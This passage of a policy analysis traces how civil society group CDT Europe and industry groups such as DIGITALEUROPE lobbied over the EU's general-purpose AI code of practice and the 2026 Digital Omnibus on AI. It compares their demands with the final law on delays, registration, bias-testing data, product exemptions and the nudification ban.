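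CDT had praised the outside assessments in March and wanted to keep them, so on this point the final code is closer to CDT's position than to the paper's. On fundamental rights, the code is closer to the narrow approach that providers favoured.

Providers also had more ways to reach the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobby papers that technology companies had "structural advantages", Euronews reported. The experts' own account partly supports this, since it lists special workshops for providers alongside the surveys and working groups open to others. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) said that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

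Civil society also had some direct contact. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues describe a civil society workshop in March 2025 where one participant spoke of the need to reduce demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. This suggests that economic pressure affected the third draft, but it doesn't show how much, because the experts also had a legal argument for the change.

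The two campaign groups also alleged that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. In June 2025, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), they announced a complaint about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

### Signatures and enforcement

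By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral AI had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Wilson Sonsini explains that a provider that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, and may face closer scrutiny.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has used its enforcement powers against any provider of general-purpose models since gaining those powers in August 2026. It is also unclear whether the office accepts the experts' narrow reading of systemic risk. If it does, a signatory could consider discrimination, conclude that the problem is not specific to advanced models, and do no more about it under the code.

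## What did CDT Europe and industry ask for in the Digital Omnibus, and what became law?

CDT Europe wanted the EU to apply the AI Act on time and keep its safeguards. Industry wanted more time, fewer duties and an exemption for products that safety laws already cover. The AI Omnibus gave industry more time and part of the exemption. It also largely kept two safeguards the Commission had proposed to weaken and added a ban on "nudification" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

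### The campaign to pause the Act

The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. During 2025, companies and trade associations argued that neither they nor the authorities would be ready. DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association representing over 56,000 businesses, says in *AI omnibus* (2026) that it had led industry's calls to simplify the Act since early 2025. The Commission was receptive. It had made cutting regulatory burdens an official aim in February 2025, as the parliamentary researcher Niestadt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

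CDT Europe and 30 other civil society groups wrote to the Commission and the member states to oppose a pause in the AI Act. The groups asked them to implement the Act quickly, without delaying or reopening it, and to appoint the national authorities that would enforce it (CDT Europe, 2025). Liberties, another rights group, dates the letter to 23 September 2025 in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), where it also urged the Commission to reject calls to "stop the clock". The day before the letter, CDT Europe brought together about 50 people from civil society, EU institutions, governments and regulators to discuss how the Act was being implemented.

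The Commission was then collecting views on simplification. Business representatives asked it to change the timetable, and NGOs disputed the need for a change. Small firms mostly asked for guidance and easier compliance, not for changes to the law. In its response, which it publicised on 6 November, CDT Europe argued that the Act already struck the right balance. A week later it joined 126 other organisations in asking the Commission to stop any attempt to reopen the EU's main digital laws.

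### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, six days after that letter. It did not assess the impact of the AI Omnibus separately, on the grounds that the changes were "technical in nature".

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. It replaced the Commission's flexible start dates with fixed ones, restored some safeguards and added the nudification ban. The Parliament adopted a similar position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, but it also wanted an exemption for AI in products such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Talks between the two on 28 April ended without agreement after about 12 hours because of this exemption, according to *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026).

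The negotiators had little time, because the original duties would apply on 2 August if they failed. They reached a deal on 7 May, according to *AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique of the outcome by the rights group ECNL. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament adopted the law on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to a note in the signed text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

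Industry and rights groups both objected to the haste, for opposite reasons. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to put the delay in a separate law so that legislators would have more time for deeper cuts to the AI Act. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, signed by forty rights groups, asked legislators to reject the whole omnibus, partly because the Commission had not assessed its impact. CDT Europe did not sign the letter, and its staff argued in March for improving the omnibus.

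### Demands and outcomes

The final column follows the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal. The industry column gives DIGITALEUROPE's requests. Other trade bodies differed on some details. Telecoms companies, for example, wanted high-risk duties to start a full year after the technical standards were in place.

| Disputed point | Commission's proposal | CDT Europe's position | Industry's position | Final law |
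|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When standards or other tools are ready, by December 2027 (listed uses) or August 2028 (products) at the latest | No delay | Fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028, in a separate law | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Registration of systems whose providers say they are not high-risk | End it | Keep it, without leaving out key information | End it, along with all other registration | Kept, with less information |
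| Sensitive data to detect bias | Allow for all AI systems, under a looser test of necessity | Stronger safeguards | Flexible rules based on data protection law | Allowed for all AI systems if "strictly necessary", under six conditions |
| AI in products already under safety law | No general exemption | No exemption | Regulate it through product laws | Machinery largely exempt; some duties can be limited for other products |
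| Nudification systems | No ban | A ban is an important step, but the duties are unclear | None stated | Banned since 2 December 2026 |

### Missing standards

Industry's main argument for delay was that the technical standards did not exist yet. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be suitably accurate but does not specify which tests a company must run. Harmonised standards fill in such details, and authorities presume that a company following them complies with the law. DIGITALEUROPE expected only a limited number of standards by mid-2026 and several not until late 2026 or 2027. It said companies then typically need at least 12 months to build them into their products. Several countries were also still setting up their authorities.

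CDT Europe responded by calling for the preparations to be finished, and in its September letter it pressed governments to appoint the authorities. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (March 2026), CDT Europe staff members Lazaro Cabrera and Maier called for high-risk safeguards to apply promptly and warned against waiting for a scandal.

Industry had the stronger case here, because new authorities could not have made up for missing standards. Companies could have complied without the standards, which are voluntary, but they would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

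However, the delay could do harm after it ends, because a system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them unless its provider changes it significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped write the Act, said that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*).

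The preamble to the final law applies this exception to whole product lines. A company that first sells a CV-sorting system in November 2027 may keep selling it to new customers for years without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the same. Under the original timetable, the company would have had to launch the system before August 2026 to qualify. Software changes often, so many systems may eventually lose the exception, but some job applicants could wait much longer than the official 16 months for the duties to protect them.

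### Products that already have safety rules

A dispute over how the AI Act treats regulated products stopped the April talks. The Act's first annex divides these products into two sections. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, alongside their own safety laws. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, and the EU has to write equivalent AI requirements into those products' own laws.

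DIGITALEUROPE wanted to move every product to Section B. Otherwise, it argued, manufacturers would have to reconcile two sets of requirements, and the bodies that certify products, already short of capacity, would need a second approval under the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the same move for medical devices in December 2025, and DIGITALEUROPE saw no reason to treat machinery or radio equipment differently.

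Lazaro Cabrera and Maier replied that exemptions would leave some products in a "gray zone" with few responsibilities and no protection for individuals. Caroli gave the example of a doll with a built-in chatbot that tells a child to do something harmful. She said that if toys moved to Section B, nobody could hold the manufacturer accountable until the EU had updated its toy safety law. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, accepted that overlapping rules could be hard for companies but warned that moving AI rules into product laws could delay the standards further.

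The final law moved only machinery from the AI Act to its own safety law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If it does so on time, the gap that CDT Europe feared should not open. Toys and medical devices stay under the AI Act, but the Commission must specify by August 2027 which duties can be limited for such products because their own safety laws protect people at least as well.

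Industry also gained from a narrower definition of "safety component", one of the categories that can make AI in a product high-risk. AI used only for convenience, user assistance or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

### Compliance costs and the public register

The third industry argument was cost. The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025) said that start-ups and small firms faced overlapping transparency duties, duplicate paperwork and assessments, and enforcement that varies between countries. It said these burdens raised costs and slowed innovation.

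The Commission estimated that its changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. The delay would account for between €68 million and €204 million. The final law keeps a weaker version of the staff duty, so the actual savings will probably be smaller.

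The Commission also wanted to spare companies some registrations. A system used in a listed area such as hiring is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, and the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. The original Act still required the provider to register the system in an EU database, but the Commission's proposal would have required the provider only to document its reasoning and show it to authorities on request.

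DIGITALEUROPE supported this and wanted to abolish the other registration duties. It argued that a central database of sensitive AI uses would attract attackers. This is a weak argument against registering hiring software, because the Act already keeps entries on biometrics, policing and migration confidential.

CDT Europe responded to the cost argument by saying that people harmed by AI need this paperwork. Under EU equality law, a job applicant must establish a preliminary case of discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, which is hard if she knows nothing about the software that rejected her. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier argued that documentation and registration can help, so cutting them saves companies money but can make decisions harder to challenge.

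The Council and the Parliament both restored the registration duty but reduced the information that providers must enter. Amnesty International and its co-signatories welcomed the duty's return but objected that both versions left out the provider's reason for exempting its system and the list of countries where the system was on sale. After the deal, EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* called deleting the duty one of the Commission's worst proposals and welcomed its failure, but still urged lawmakers to reject the law.

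CDT Europe lost on a related demand for stronger remedies. Anyone can complain to an authority under the AI Act, but the authority does not have to reply or investigate. The Commission had also withdrawn a proposed AI liability law that would have helped claimants get evidence before going to court. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier therefore wanted stronger collective actions and a reversed burden of proof in AI cases. The preamble to the final law, which explains the changes to the Act, describes no new remedy for individuals.

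### Sensitive data and bias tests

To check whether hiring software ranks members of an ethnic minority lower, a tester usually needs to know which applicants belong to that minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and users of all AI systems and models, and dropping the requirement that use of the data be "strictly" necessary.

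CDT Europe had asked for more bias testing in the code of practice, and in the omnibus it asked for stronger safeguards on the data used for it. DIGITALEUROPE objected to applying a fixed list of safeguards to every case. For example, a duty to delete the data once a bias is corrected could clash with other laws that require companies to keep records.

The final law has the wider scope but restores the strict necessity requirement. A company must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also limit reuse, control access, keep the data from other parties, record its reasons and eventually delete the data. Industry got permission for more companies to run such tests, but not the flexible rules that DIGITALEUROPE wanted.

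### The ban on nudification systems

The Commission's proposal did not include this ban. DIGITALEUROPE took no position on it in its paper, which it published a month before the Council added the ban.

Soares reported that CDT Europe's researchers Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier considered the ban an important step but criticised the drafts on two points. The drafts would require providers to have "effective" safeguards but gave little indication of what that meant. Because the ban covers only images made without consent, providers might also have to verify consent, which could threaten people's privacy.

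The final text deals better with the first point than the second. It bans a system from the market if the system is intended to make such images, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests and filtering its output, and sets the state of the art as the standard for them. But under the preamble, systems intended for making intimate images should collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Doing so must comply with data protection law, but the privacy risk that Seck and Maier described remains.

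The start date was a compromise. McNamara had hoped the ban could apply from July 2026, and the Council had suggested around February 2027. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, the date given in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Why a matching outcome does not prove influence

Industry's clearest win was the delay, and it also got part of what it wanted on products. CDT Europe's side did better on registration and on the strict necessity requirement for sensitive data. These outcomes don't show who persuaded the legislators.

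The Council restored both safeguards on 13 March, five days before Lazaro Cabrera and Maier's article appeared, so the article cannot have been the cause. CDT Europe's earlier lobbying may have helped, but many others wanted the same changes. In January, the EU's data protection authorities opposed ending registration and called for strict limits on the use of sensitive data. The European doctors' association wanted both safeguards back, and the consumer organisation BEUC criticised the Commission's changes on both points. In February, a group of civil society organisations wrote a letter solely about registration.

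The same caution applies to industry. Governments had their own reasons to want a delay, because the standards were late and many governments had missed their deadline for naming authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, also supported tying the dates to the standards. DIGITALEUROPE did not get everything it asked for. For example, it wanted an extra 12 months for companies to start labelling AI-generated content, but the final law gives four, and only to providers whose systems were already on the market.

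There is better evidence that business helped choose the subjects of the omnibus. At one Commission "reality check", the organisers held an electronic poll on which provisions were unnecessarily burdensome for industry, according to a report by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, cited by Soares. Such a poll would favour the complaints of whoever was invited. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory also described a consultation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry.

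### The data omnibus

The other half of the package was still being negotiated after the May deal on AI, according to Naranjo and Day's *Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*. It is unclear how far it has got since. As EESC's *Digital Omnibus* explains, the Commission's proposal would change the definition of personal data, clarify that companies can have a "legitimate interest" in using it to train AI, and create a single place to report cybersecurity breaches. In November 2025, before the proposal came out, CDT Europe opposed reopening these laws in the letter it signed with 126 other organisations. In March 2026 Lazaro Cabrera and Maier described the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as a target of deregulation. They value it because it lets people take action against companies that misuse their data and regulators that fail to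 enforce the rules, and the AI Act gives people no comparable rights.
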